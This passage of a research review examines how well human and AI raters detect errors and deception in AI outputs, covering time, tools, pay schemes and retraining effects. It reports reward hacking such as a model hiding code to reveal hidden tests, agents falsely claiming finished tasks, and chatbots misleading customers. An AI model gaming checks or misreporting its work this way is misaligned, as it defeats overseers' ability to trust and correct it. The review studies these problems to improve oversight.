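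Length may not be the cause, because the datasets also differ in their tasks, kinds of hack and labelling methods. Quan and colleagues therefore don't claim to explain the gap. They also didn't test judges that saw only an agent's final result, so their study doesn't show how many more hacks the full record exposes.

All the judges in RH-Detect were AI models. Time would be a serious problem for human raters reading the same records. Quan and colleagues excluded records longer than 32,000 tokens, but 32,000 tokens of ordinary English is still about 24,000 words, which would take about 100 minutes to read at a typical speed. Records full of code and computer output could take longer.

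### When detected cheating decides the score

Whether evaluators notice hacks, and how they count the ones they notice, can greatly change their estimate of what a model can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, ran into this problem when it measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

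METR counts it as cheating when a model scores better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions on one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

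METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, about 24 times as long. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

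An evaluator who checked only whether each submission passed would have gotten roughly the highest figure. The lowest figure may be too low, because the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. It may also be too high, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success.

METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It relied partly on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model's abilities on software and research tasks weren't far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

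METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats. A later model that is caught cheating less often might be more honest, might have had clearer instructions, or might have become better at hiding what it did.

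## Does paying raters for accuracy buy more checking?

Paying raters for accuracy can make them check more, but it improves their accuracy only if checking exposes the error and they have time left to check. In experiments with mazes and distorted images, bonuses made people rely less on an AI's answers. On reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers, stakes worth more than a month's income made students think for longer but hardly improved their performance. None of these tasks involved rating text from a language model.

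### When accepting pays better than checking

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule for when a rational person accepts an AI's answer instead of working out their own. The person earns a reward g for a right answer and loses a penalty b for a wrong one, however they reached it. Working out an answer also takes effort, which costs them c. P(AI) is the chance that the AI is right, and P(own) is the chance that the person would be right after doing the work. The expected payoffs are

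accepting: P(AI) × g − (1 − P(AI)) × b

working it out: P(own) × g − (1 − P(own)) × b − c

Accepting pays at least as well when

P(AI) ≥ P(own) − c / (g + b)

The stake, g + b, is how much more a right answer pays than a wrong one. The cost of effort divided by the stake is the most accuracy a rater will give up to avoid the work. Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one earns nothing, and avoiding the effort is worth 1.5 pence to the rater. The rater will give up as much as 1.5/6, or 25 percentage points, so someone who would be right 80% of the time alone will accept any AI answer with at least a 55% chance of being right.

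This person knows that their own answer would probably be better, but the extra accuracy may not be worth the work. Overreliance therefore doesn't require poor judgment or misplaced trust. Higher stakes or easier work will shrink the accuracy gap they will accept, but the gap disappears only if the work takes no effort.

A rater has a similar choice between accepting an output at face value and checking it. Checking pays if

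gain in the chance of a correct verdict × stake > cost of checking

### Three minutes for $1.50

Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so the stake was $1.50. In the formula, b is −$1.50 because a wrong verdict still earned money. For a rater who values their time at $15 an hour, three minutes cost $0.75. Using all three minutes therefore pays only if it raises the chance of a correct verdict by at least 50 percentage points, such as from 50% to 100%.

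The readers gained far less than that. Before RLHF, they judged 57 to 59% of answers correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. The extra 7 to 9 points earned them 11 to 14 cents for three minutes of work, so the added pay for checking came to less than $3 an hour. After RLHF with the general reward model, they judged 52% correctly and earned about 3 cents more than they would have by guessing.

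Yet the readers used the full three minutes, perhaps partly because Wen and colleagues had already screened out the careless ones. The researchers monitored the practice items, and a reader who expected them to keep watching risked losing the whole job, which was worth much more than $1.50. They also asked for a written reason with each verdict. That is hard to write without looking at the argument, and some of the three minutes probably went on typing.

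Readers may also have had little to gain by finishing early. If each reader had a set number of questions, working faster would have freed some time but earned no extra money. With an unlimited supply of questions, rushing would have paid far more. A reader who guessed after 30 seconds would have averaged $2.25 per question, or $270 an hour, compared with about $47 an hour for one who took three minutes and was right 58% of the time. Habit and conscientiousness probably also kept readers from rushing.

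These readers had already reached the three-minute cap, so a larger bonus couldn't have given them more time. It could only have changed how they used it, perhaps by leading them to look up a quotation instead of rereading the argument.

Parrish and colleagues' crowdworkers, by contrast, often left 20 seconds or more of their time limit unused. At $15 an hour, 20 seconds of work was worth about 8 cents, and a right answer earned an extra 40 cents. Staying another 20 seconds therefore paid off only if it raised the chance of being right by about 21 percentage points, so a larger bonus might have persuaded them to stay longer.

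The same bonus can buy more checking if tools lower the cost of each check. If a search box lets a rater test a quotation in 15 seconds, the check costs about 6 cents of the rater's time. At Wen and colleagues' stakes, it would pay for itself if it raised the chance of a correct verdict by about 4 percentage points.

### Why rare errors weaken the incentive

A bonus for accuracy buys less checking when the AI makes fewer mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can hand a task to an AI and choose how carefully to check the result. In their model, the benefit of checking is proportional to the chance that the AI is wrong.

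The same is true for a rater who accepts every output they don't check. If checking never leads them to reject a correct output, then

value of checking = stake × share of outputs that are wrong × chance that checking exposes the error

Suppose the stake is $1.50 per output and a check exposes 60% of errors. If half the outputs are wrong, checking each one is worth 45 cents, or 108 seconds of a rater's time at $15 an hour. If only 5% are wrong, checking is worth 4.5 cents, or about 11 seconds. A developer would have to raise the stake to $15 per output to restore the original incentive, and the remaining errors might take longer to find.

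A developer could instead pay more for catching errors than for accepting good work, but this would also make raters more willing to reject. If a correct rejection earns $3, a correct acceptance earns $1 and mistakes earn nothing, raters earn more on average by rejecting any output that they think has less than a 75% chance of being correct. They would miss fewer errors partly because they rejected more outputs.

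Huang and colleagues also find that a small difference in workers' ability to detect errors can move them from careful checking to none. A modest raise might therefore greatly change how much a few raters check without affecting most of them. In their model, stronger incentives for the worker don't always benefit the employer. These are mathematical results that assume rational workers, though, and the readers who spent 75 cents' worth of time to earn 14 cents evidently didn't behave as the model assumes.

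### Fifty cents instead of one

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a larger bonus reduces overreliance. In the experiment, 114 American crowdworkers had to find the one correct exit out of four in mazes on a 50-by-50 grid. A simulated AI suggested an exit. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, in random order.

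People accepted wrong suggestions less often when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. The difference was 0.93 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). If that scale is log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions for 1 cent would accept about 28% for 50 cents (95% interval 19% to 40%).

Making the suggestions easier to check had a larger effect. Half of the participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following it. Highlighting reduced overreliance by 2.47 on the same scale, more than twice the effect of a 50-fold increase in the bonus. The comparison is rough, since each person experienced both bonuses but only one kind of help.

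The evidence about money is also weaker than it looks from the number of participants. From the description of the design, each person appears to have seen only two wrong suggestions at each bonus level. The bonus comparison leaves out mazes where the AI was right, so it can't show whether higher pay made people reject more correct suggestions.

Incentives are more likely to work with mazes because anyone patient enough can find the exit. Vasconcelos and colleagues first tried a reading task, in which they varied the explanations and the length of the Wikipedia passage (one or five paragraphs) but not the pay. The effects looked small, so they stopped early and switched to mazes. They suspect that even five paragraphs were too easy to skim.

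### Paying people to work without the AI

Holstein and colleagues tested a bonus for being right without accepting the AI's answer, designed to remove the advantage of accepting. A bonus of c / P(own) exactly cancels the cost of effort, where c is that cost and P(own) is the person's chance of being right on their own. Someone whose effort costs 1 penny and who is right half the time would need a bonus of 2 pence.

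In one experiment, 180 people, 60 under each of three pay schemes, tried to identify what distorted photographs showed. They saw each image with the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence. They could accept that answer or go to another screen, where it was no longer shown, and choose among 16 categories themselves. They had five minutes for up to 30 images.

Every scheme paid at most £1.80 on top of a £1 fee. The ordinary scheme paid only for right answers. The flat bonus rewarded any right answer given on the second screen, while the targeted bonus rewarded such answers only for the half of the images on which the AI's confidence was below 50%.

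| | Ordinary pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic reward for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for answering without accepting | None | 3p | 6p on half the images |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| AI answers accepted, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| AI answers accepted, where people outperform the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| AI answers accepted, where the AI outperforms people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
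| Right answers, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers, where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses sharply reduced reliance on the AI, but the overall figures probably exaggerate the change. Holstein and colleagues gave the most weight to participants who almost always or almost never accepted the AI's answers. As a result, the overall acceptance rate for the flat bonus is lower than the rate for any of the three kinds of image in the experiment. If the three kinds of image are weighted equally, the acceptance rate is 48% with ordinary pay, 21% with the flat bonus and 33% with the targeted bonus.

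The best measure of overreliance here is how often people accepted the AI's answer on images where people usually do better. The targeted bonus lowered this rate by 9 points, much less than the 31-point fall in the overall figures. Both bonuses also discouraged people from accepting the AI's answers on images where the AI does better.

The effect on accuracy is doubtful. The targeted bonus improved overall accuracy by 1 point, which Holstein and colleagues report as a standardized difference of 0.09. With 60 people per group, this would normally give a t-value of about 0.5, far below the conventional threshold of about 2. They report 5.0, perhaps because of the weighting. By the same calculation, the 7-point improvement on images where people outperform the AI would have a t-value of about 1.4, which is higher but still below 2. Accuracy on all the images that carried the targeted bonus was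 only 1.3 points higher than with ordinary pay.

People also worked more slowly with the targeted bonus and reported more mental effort. Multiplying their accuracy by the number of images they completed gives about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 for ordinary pay and 17.0 for the flat bonus. A developer with a fixed amount of rater time might therefore get fewer correct verdicts by encouraging raters to be more careful.

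People could game the flat bonus by declining the AI's answer even when they agreed with it, then entering the same answer on the next screen to collect the extra money. Answers that matched the AI's in this way were more common with the flat bonus (45%) than with the targeted bonus (32%) or ordinary pay (17%). Some matches were surely honest, because people who worked on more images themselves would often reach the same right answer as the AI. But several participants admitted they chose the second screen for the money.

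The flat bonus was probably too generous because people worked faster than expected. Holstein and colleagues set it by assuming that each image would take 20 seconds to identify, but participants with the flat bonus took 11 seconds per image and accepted few of the AI's answers. A developer who pays raters for each source they cite or test they write could have the same problem, since citing an unread source or writing an easy test takes almost no effort.

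### When effort doesn't improve the answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, studied whether much larger payments would stop people from making well-known errors of reasoning. Enke and colleagues gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that tested four of these:

- neglecting base rates, or how common something is in general
- anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate
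- failing to reason through hypothetical cases
- relying on a tempting intuition

Enke and colleagues gave some students no financial incentive, some the usual stakes for a laboratory experiment, and some stakes 100 times as high, worth more than a month's income. The highest stakes increased response times by 40%, but performance improved slightly or not at all. The largest gains came from relying less on intuition. The bias did not come close to disappearing in any of the tasks.

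Lack of effort alone doesn't easily explain these results. Under Holstein and colleagues' rule, multiplying the stake by 100 shrinks the margin to a hundredth of its size, so most mistakes should have disappeared if students had made them mainly to save effort. More likely, many students didn't know what they were doing wrong and spent the extra time on the same faulty reasoning. A rater who finds a misleading argument convincing may also spend extra time repeating the same faulty reasoning.

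Pay helps more when people know how to improve their work. Holstein and colleagues report that *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues, 2015) found that paying for performance raises quality only on tasks where more effort leads to better results. Solving mazes is clearly such a task, and answering questions about long passages, like those in QuALITY, probably is too.

This may be why a larger bonus helped in the maze experiment while much larger stakes did so little in Nairobi. For RLHF raters, the effect of pay should depend on the kind of error. Paying for accuracy could encourage them to look up a suspicious quotation, but it would do little about an error they couldn't recognise from the evidence in front of them.

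### Paying raters to agree

Paying for accuracy requires gold labels, which developers don't have for most outputs. A cheaper method is to pay raters for agreeing with one another. This rewards good work when most raters are right, but it also rewards mistakes that most of them share.

Paying raters for agreeing with each other can discourage careful checking. In Wen and colleagues' study, readers accepted 70% of wrong answers after RLHF with the general reward model. If such raters earned $1.50 whenever their verdict matched that of another rater chosen at random, accepting a typical wrong answer would earn $1.05 on average, while rejecting it would earn 45 cents. A rater who found the error and rejected the answer would therefore lose 60 cents on average, as well as the time spent checking.

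Before RLHF, readers accepted 47% of these wrong answers, so a rater would have earned slightly more by rejecting one (80 cents) than by accepting it (70 cents). If training makes errors more convincing, it can reverse this, so that raters earn less by rejecting a wrong answer. A rater who spots the error in a persuasive argument has good reason to expect that others will miss it, though raters can't be sure what others will say, and some would report the error anyway.

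Shaw and colleagues found that workers judged more accurately when they were paid and also asked to consider their peers' responses than when they were only paid (*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, 2011, cited by Holstein and colleagues).

Bonuses are safer when they depend on agreement with better-equipped raters, who judge a random sample of the same outputs. If they judge one output in ten and ordinary raters can't tell which, a $15 bonus on each sampled output is worth the same on average as $1.50 on every output. Ordinary raters then have no reason to copy a mistake common among their peers, unless the better-equipped raters make it too.

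### Paying for confidence

A payment scheme is a proper scoring rule if raters can expect to earn the most by stating their true confidence. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their payments to programmers didn't meet this condition. If p is a rater's chance of being right, the expected payments were

claiming 100% confidence: 9p + (1 − p) = 1 + 8p dollars

claiming 75% confidence: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p dollars

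claiming to be unsure: 2 dollars

Claiming certainty pays a rater more than claiming 75% whenever their chance of being right is above one-sixth. With only two possible verdicts, a rater can always choose one they think is at least 50% likely to be right, so claiming certainty always pays best.

The quadratic rule is a common proper alternative. With a maximum payment of $9, it pays $9 × (1 − (1 − q)²) for a right verdict and $9 × (1 − q²) for a wrong one, where q is the rater's stated confidence. The table compares the two schemes for a rater who is really 75% sure.

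| Stated confidence | Wen and colleagues: right / wrong | Expected pay | Quadratic rule: right / wrong | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 / $1 | $7.00 | $9 / $0 | $6.75 |
| 75% | $4 / $2 | $3.50 | $8.44 / $3.94 | $7.31 |
| 50% | $2 / $2 | $2.00 | $6.75 / $6.75 | $6.75 |

Paying raters to report their confidence honestly can give them less reason to check. Under Wen and colleagues' payments, going from a random guess to certainty raised a programmer's expected pay by $4, from $5 to $9. Under this quadratic rule, the same change would add only $2.25, less than the $2.50 that ten minutes of work is worth at $15 an hour. A developer could strengthen the incentive by scaling up all the payments, but would then have to spend more or fine raters for confident mistakes.

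The programmers didn't take full advantage of Wen and colleagues' payment scheme, since they often claimed only 75% confidence. They may not have done the arithmetic, or they may have preferred to answer honestly.

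## When raters are better equipped, does deception shrink or move?

Better tools can reduce the number of wrong outputs that raters accept from a given model. The gain may not last if developers then train a model on those raters' feedback, because the model can learn to make errors that the tools don't reveal. The evidence so far covers only parts of this sequence. Errors tend to survive where raters can't check them, but in an experiment with simulated raters, training on better-informed feedback made chatbots more honest overall.

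### Three separate claims

Suppose a developer gives raters a search engine. Three different things might then be true:

- Raters accept fewer of the model's wrong outputs.
- The wrong outputs they still accept are mostly of kinds that a search can't expose.
- A model trained against these raters makes more errors of those kinds.

Only the last claim involves a change in the model. Researchers can test the others with a fixed-output comparison, in which raters under different conditions judge the same outputs. Si and colleagues did this when they showed people the same ChatGPT explanations with and without Wikipedia passages. Because the outputs stay the same, such an experiment can't show how a model would adapt. Testing that requires a retraining comparison, in which researchers train copies of one model against each kind of rater and compare the copies' errors. Retraining costs far more,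 and none of the experiments with Wikipedia passages, quotations or bonuses included it.

### How retraining could undo the gain

Suppose 70% of a model's wrong outputs contain checkable errors, such as an invented statistic, and 30% contain uncheckable ones, such as a misleading selection of true facts. Without a search tool, raters accept 60% of the checkable errors and 50% of the uncheckable ones. With the tool, they accept 20% of the checkable errors and still accept 50% of the uncheckable ones. Training against raters who have the tool then shifts the mix to 10% checkable and 90% uncheckable.

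| | Checkable errors: share / accepted | Uncheckable errors: share / accepted | False positive rate | Uncheckable share of accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 70% / 60% | 30% / 50% | 57% | 26% |
| Tool, same model | 70% / 20% | 30% / 50% | 29% | 52% |
| Tool, retrained model | 10% / 20% | 90% / 50% | 47% | 96% |

The tool lowers the false positive rate by 28 points, and retraining gives back 18 of them.

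The last column shows that uncheckable errors rise from 26% to 52% of the errors raters accept once they have the tool, although the model is the same. A majority of uncheckable errors among accepted errors is therefore no evidence that the model has learned to make them.

If raters keep accepting half of the uncheckable errors, the false positive rate can't rise above 50%, so some of the gain from the tool would remain. But training may also make those errors more convincing. If raters started accepting 65% of them, the false positive rate would reach 60.5%, higher than before raters had the tool.

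The false positive rate also doesn't measure how often the model is wrong. Suppose the original model is wrong 50% of the time and the retrained model 30%. When raters have the tool, the false positive rate rises from 29% to 47% after retraining, but the share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted falls slightly, from 14.5% to 14.1%. Users would meet about as many undetected errors as before, but almost all of them would be uncheckable.

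### When honest work pays better

Whether errors move depends on which kind of output earns the most reward. Suppose raters accept 80% of correct outputs, and a model that attempts a question honestly either gets it right, with probability s, or makes a checkable error. Its chance of acceptance is

without the tool: 80% × s + 60% × (1 − s) = 60% + 20% × s

with the tool: 80% × s + 20% × (1 − s) = 20% + 60% × s

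An uncheckable error has a 50% chance of being accepted with or without the tool. Without the tool, an honest attempt always has a better chance than that, even on a question the model cannot answer. With the tool, it has a better chance only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The tool removes the reward for honest mistakes, as intended, but on hard questions this makes an uncheckable error the choice most likely to be accepted.

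The main way to keep deception from moving is to make correct work the easier route to reward. Developers can do this by training the model to be more capable, choosing questions it can answer, or giving it the information it needs. In the reading task, for example, accuracy rose along with reward when Chandna, Fluri and Carroll restored the full story and changed the model and prompts.

They can also reward the model for admitting that it doesn't know. In the example, an admission that earned 55% of the reward for an accepted answer would earn more than an uncheckable error. But the model would then also decline questions it had up to a 58% chance of getting right. Raters could instead reject more claims that they can't verify, but they would also reject some correct work.

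Reinforcement learning also strengthens only behaviour that the model sometimes produces, so an uncheckable error that the model never makes won't spread, no matter how many raters would accept it. Still, penalizing visible misbehaviour has sometimes made it less visible instead of eliminating it.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* develops a mathematical theory of this problem. In it, the rater sees only part of what an agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever attempt seems better given that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats these preferences as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited feedback, it therefore favours the behaviour with the highest apparent value, meaning the value a rater would expect from what they can see.

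The central theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. If RLHF favours behaviour that isn't truly optimal over behaviour that is, the favoured behaviour must have at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, in which raters overestimate the agent more than they would if it behaved optimally. The other is overjustification, in which the agent does worse work because it keeps raters from underestimating it. The paper compares overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

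Both faults can appear in the same task. In one example, an agent is supposed to install the software library NumPy. A successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log that the rater reads, so an empty log could mean that the agent succeeded or that it never tried. The agent can also produce a long log, which the rater would prefer not to read. When simulated raters mostly trusted an empty log, the trained agent deceived them by skipping the installation. When they mostly distrusted it, the agent installed the library but produced the long log, which proved that it had done the work but wasted the rater's time. The quiet installation was best in both cases.

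Under the theory's assumptions, raters' choices would contain enough information to identify the best behaviour if raters saw everything, but a tool that shows them more without showing them everything doesn't guarantee this. The theorem doesn't establish how large the remaining fault must be, so it allows for deception to shrink a great deal as raters see more.

Developers might instead leave the raters' view as it is and correct for what the raters can't see. This can fail even with unlimited feedback and exact knowledge of the raters' beliefs. In the example with hidden error messages, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so developers can't learn from the raters' choices how much they would mind the hiding. In four small tests with simulated raters, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. The corrected version found it in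 three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

### Errors that survive the check

Checking quotations can change the form of an error without eliminating it. A rater who confirms that a quotation is genuine and supports the answer will catch invented quotations, but may not notice that the next page of the source contradicts the answer. A model could then earn reward by quoting selectively.

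Citations have a similar weakness if people count them instead of reading them. *Search Arena* (Angelopoulos, Darrell and Norouzi, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared answers from search-enabled language models. The number of citations influenced people's preferences even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. The links gave voters a way to check the answers, but they also made weakly supported answers look credible. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most participants never clicked a link.

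Training on such votes would reward a model for adding citations whether or not they were relevant. Angelopoulos and colleagues studied what people prefer, so their result shows that this incentive exists, but not that training would produce more irrelevant citations.

AI judges of computer-using agents also miss errors that aren't obvious from the evidence they are given. These agents click, type and run commands on a person's behalf. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 records of agents' work, 57% of which ended in failure. Three people labelled each record independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges saw the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the last five screenshots.

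Overall, the judges wrongly accepted about three failed runs for every successful run they wrongly rejected. In two-thirds of all their mistakes, they accepted an unfinished task. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, accepted 11% of failed runs in the full set and 30% in a set of 284 hard cases. In many of the hard cases, the agent claimed to have finished but hadn't.

Sun and colleagues varied the number of screenshots from one to sixteen, and the judge's accuracy changed by only two or three points, with no clear trend. Removing the agent's text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, so the text clearly helps. But the agent writes that text, and a confident false claim in it can mislead the judge. An agent trained against such judges could presumably earn more reward by making false claims, but Sun and colleagues did not train agents to test this.

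They also ran judges on OSWorld, an earlier benchmark of desktop tasks with its own automatic checks. Across eight judges, 88% of the errors were false positives, which were concentrated in long runs and in applications where success is hard to verify. In runs longer than 16 steps, accuracy was 57% instead of 76%, and the reported false positive rate was 37% instead of 20%.

These false positive rates are probably shares of all runs, not just failed ones. With 76% accuracy, the judges were wrong about 24% of runs, and 88% of those errors is 21% of all runs. The same calculation gives 38% for long runs, and both results are close to the reported rates. If the rates are shares of all runs, the rate may be higher for long runs because more of them failed, even if the judges accepted no larger a share of the failures. Failed runs in OSReward's own data were markedly longer than successful ones.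 OSWorld's automatic checks are also imperfect, so some of the judges' apparent errors may have been correct verdicts.

Sun and colleagues say accuracy dropped because five final screenshots can't confirm that a long task is complete. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that extra screenshots didn't help on their own benchmark. Some runs there lasted 100 steps, so even sixteen screenshots could have missed the relevant moment. Alternatively, the judges may have paid little attention to the extra screenshots, or averaging across all runs could have hidden an improvement on the long ones.

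Sun and colleagues trained their own judges to catch false claims of success. After training, their smaller judge accepted 14% of failed runs, down from 40%, but it also accepted fewer successful ones (87%, down from 99%). Its d-prime, a measure of how well it told success from failure, fell from about 2.5 to 2.2, so by this measure training made it stricter but not more discerning. The strictness still helped because the original judge had been far too lenient, and average accuracy on the two kinds of run rose from 79% to 86%.

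### Advice judged by its consequences

Advice is often easier to judge after someone has followed it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether having raters wait for the outcome would make chatbots more honest. In the main task, a chatbot could see the features of three products and advised a customer who couldn't see them. With ordinary feedback, the rater judged the service right after the conversation. With hindsight feedback, the rater first learned how the customer's decision turned out.

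Liang and colleagues ran a retraining comparison, training copies of the same model on each kind of feedback. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played both customer and rater during training and simulated the outcomes. The researchers then scored how well customers had actually done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. Any other purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

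The table gives results for Llama 2 7B with simulated customers and for Llama 3 8B in a study of 200 people.

| | Trained on ordinary feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: true score | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
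| People: true score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A true score of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked a feature they needed, because only that outcome scores below zero. Yet they were almost completely satisfied. In one example, the chatbot trained on ordinary feedback claimed that two of the three products had the 8K screen the customer wanted, when none did. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback told the customer that none was suitable.

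Before they learned the outcome, the people in the study gave the two chatbots almost the same average rating, even though one was much more misleading than the other. More time to think might not have helped them, because they had no other source of information about the products.

Deception could still have moved, because hindsight was only partial. In the human study, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, but people who bought nothing learned nothing more. A chatbot could have falsely told customers that no product was suitable, or steered them towards an expensive one, without this feedback exposing it. The true score counts both harms, because a needlessly missed purchase scores 0 when the customer could have scored up to 1, and overpaying also lowers the score. The average true score still rose by about 0.6, so gains elsewhere outweighed any such harm.

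The result with simulated customers is less conclusive. A chatbot that persuaded every customer to buy nothing would score 0, and the one trained on hindsight feedback scored only 0.18.

Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to raters seeing a simulated outcome that doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims about the product. A rater who judges immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by exaggerating. Once the rater has seen the simulated outcome, exaggeration can't make a bad product look good. The simulation doesn't need to be very accurate. When the smaller Llama 2 model simulated the outcomes for its own training, the true score still reached 0.12.

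A model rewarded for raters' approval can influence some of the evidence they check, because it chooses its citations and writes the account of its own work. Evidence that the model can't influence should be harder to exploit, although the model can still exploit whatever that evidence leaves out.

Late consequences are one such gap. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how far a comparison can go wrong if the rater sees only N steps into the future:

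largest error = γ^(N+1) × (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the highest possible total is 10. A rater who sees 10 steps ahead could be wrong by up to 3.1, and one who sees 50 steps ahead by up to 0.05. A chatbot could therefore still gain from advice whose harm takes a long time to appear.

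Liang and colleagues also ran the shopping chatbots through four unrelated hallucination tests, which measure how well a model avoids or recognises made-up information. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.44 before the feedback training, 0.43 after ordinary feedback and 0.50 after hindsight feedback. Becoming more honest about products evidently didn't make the model less honest on these tests. Still, the experiments used choices whose outcomes were easy to score, and no human raters took part in the training.

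### Training against a faulty test suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a retraining comparison with automatic tests instead of raters. Zhang preregistered the main analyses and trained copies of a small code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 short programming problems. Some copies earned reward for passing the roughly three tests that come with each problem, while others had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Both groups trained for 400 steps under otherwise identical conditions.

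The weak tests accept the same wrong programs every time, so a model could in principle learn to write those programs. The copies trained on weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the other copies. But on new problems, scored with the larger set of tests, they did only 0.20 points worse (90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse). The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set hardly changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last.

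The faulty tests inflated the score without measurably harming the model's ability or teaching it to exploit them. Zhang argues that they mostly rewarded errors the model already made. Sampling 16 programs per problem before training predicted fairly well where undeserved reward would appear (a rank correlation of 0.80). In 9 of the 11 persistent sources of such reward that Zhang examined, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the accepted errors of untrained models as among those of trained models.

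The way the training method assigns reward helps explain this. It generates eight programs for a problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. A wrong program that passes the weak tests earns the same reward as a correct one, so training doesn't favor the wrong one when both are present. But in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed the weak tests failed the larger set. Only wrong programs earned reward in those groups, much as uncheckable errors have the advantage when a model can't do the work correctly.

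Even the larger set of tests was an imperfect gold label. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed it and found that only about 48% were really wrong (95% interval: 36% to 60%). In many other cases, the tests were at fault. Under the first version of the review rules, the figure was 69%.

The study is less informative about whether errors move when the check improves. Zhang used the larger set of tests both to reward the better-checked copies and to score the results, so a model that had learned to fool those tests would have scored well. The larger set doesn't include all the original tests, and 1.4% of the programs it rewarded failed the original ones. Zhang therefore rescored two other small models, trained the same way, on the new problems using both sets combined. Scores fell by 0.2 to 0.9 points, and by almost the same amount whichever tests the model had trained on. There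 was no sign that better checking had shifted errors towards those that only the original tests catch, but errors that neither set catches would have stayed hidden.

Zhang doesn't claim that these results hold for larger models, longer training or longer tasks. Exploitation didn't grow in an 800-step follow-up with the two other models, but for one of them the follow-up would probably have missed a rise of about four points. Zhang is the sole author and used language models to run the training and analysis, so independent replication would be valuable.

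By contrast, Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to more often write incorrect programs that passed raters' own tests. It was larger and worked on algorithmic problems, where it may more often have been unable to find a correct solution. The studies also measured different things, since Zhang had no human raters to persuade.

An exploratory part of Zhang's study suggests that a stronger model's errors are harder to detect. The AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared correct programs with wrong ones that had passed the weak tests. It scored the correct program higher about 89% of the time when a small model had written both, but only 62% of the time when it had written them itself. A second judge did about as badly on DeepSeek's programs, so bias towards its own work probably wasn't the main reason. The sets of programs also differed in other ways, but checks that work on one model may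 well be too weak for a more capable successor. A crossed design, in which both kinds of rater evaluate models trained against each kind, could separate the effects of such changes in the model from those of changes in the check.

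## How could an experiment separate the effects of time, tools and effort?

An experiment could separate these effects by testing raters on the same outputs under every combination of time cap, tool and pay. This would show whether better conditions reduce the extra errors that raters miss after RLHF. To find out whether errors then move to places the raters can't check, researchers would also have to train new models on ratings from each condition. No experiment described so far did both with human raters.

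### One set of outputs, eight groups of raters

Wen and colleagues provide most of the template. They hid which version of the model wrote each output, assigned questions at random and never showed a rater the same question twice. The new experiment would vary what they held constant:

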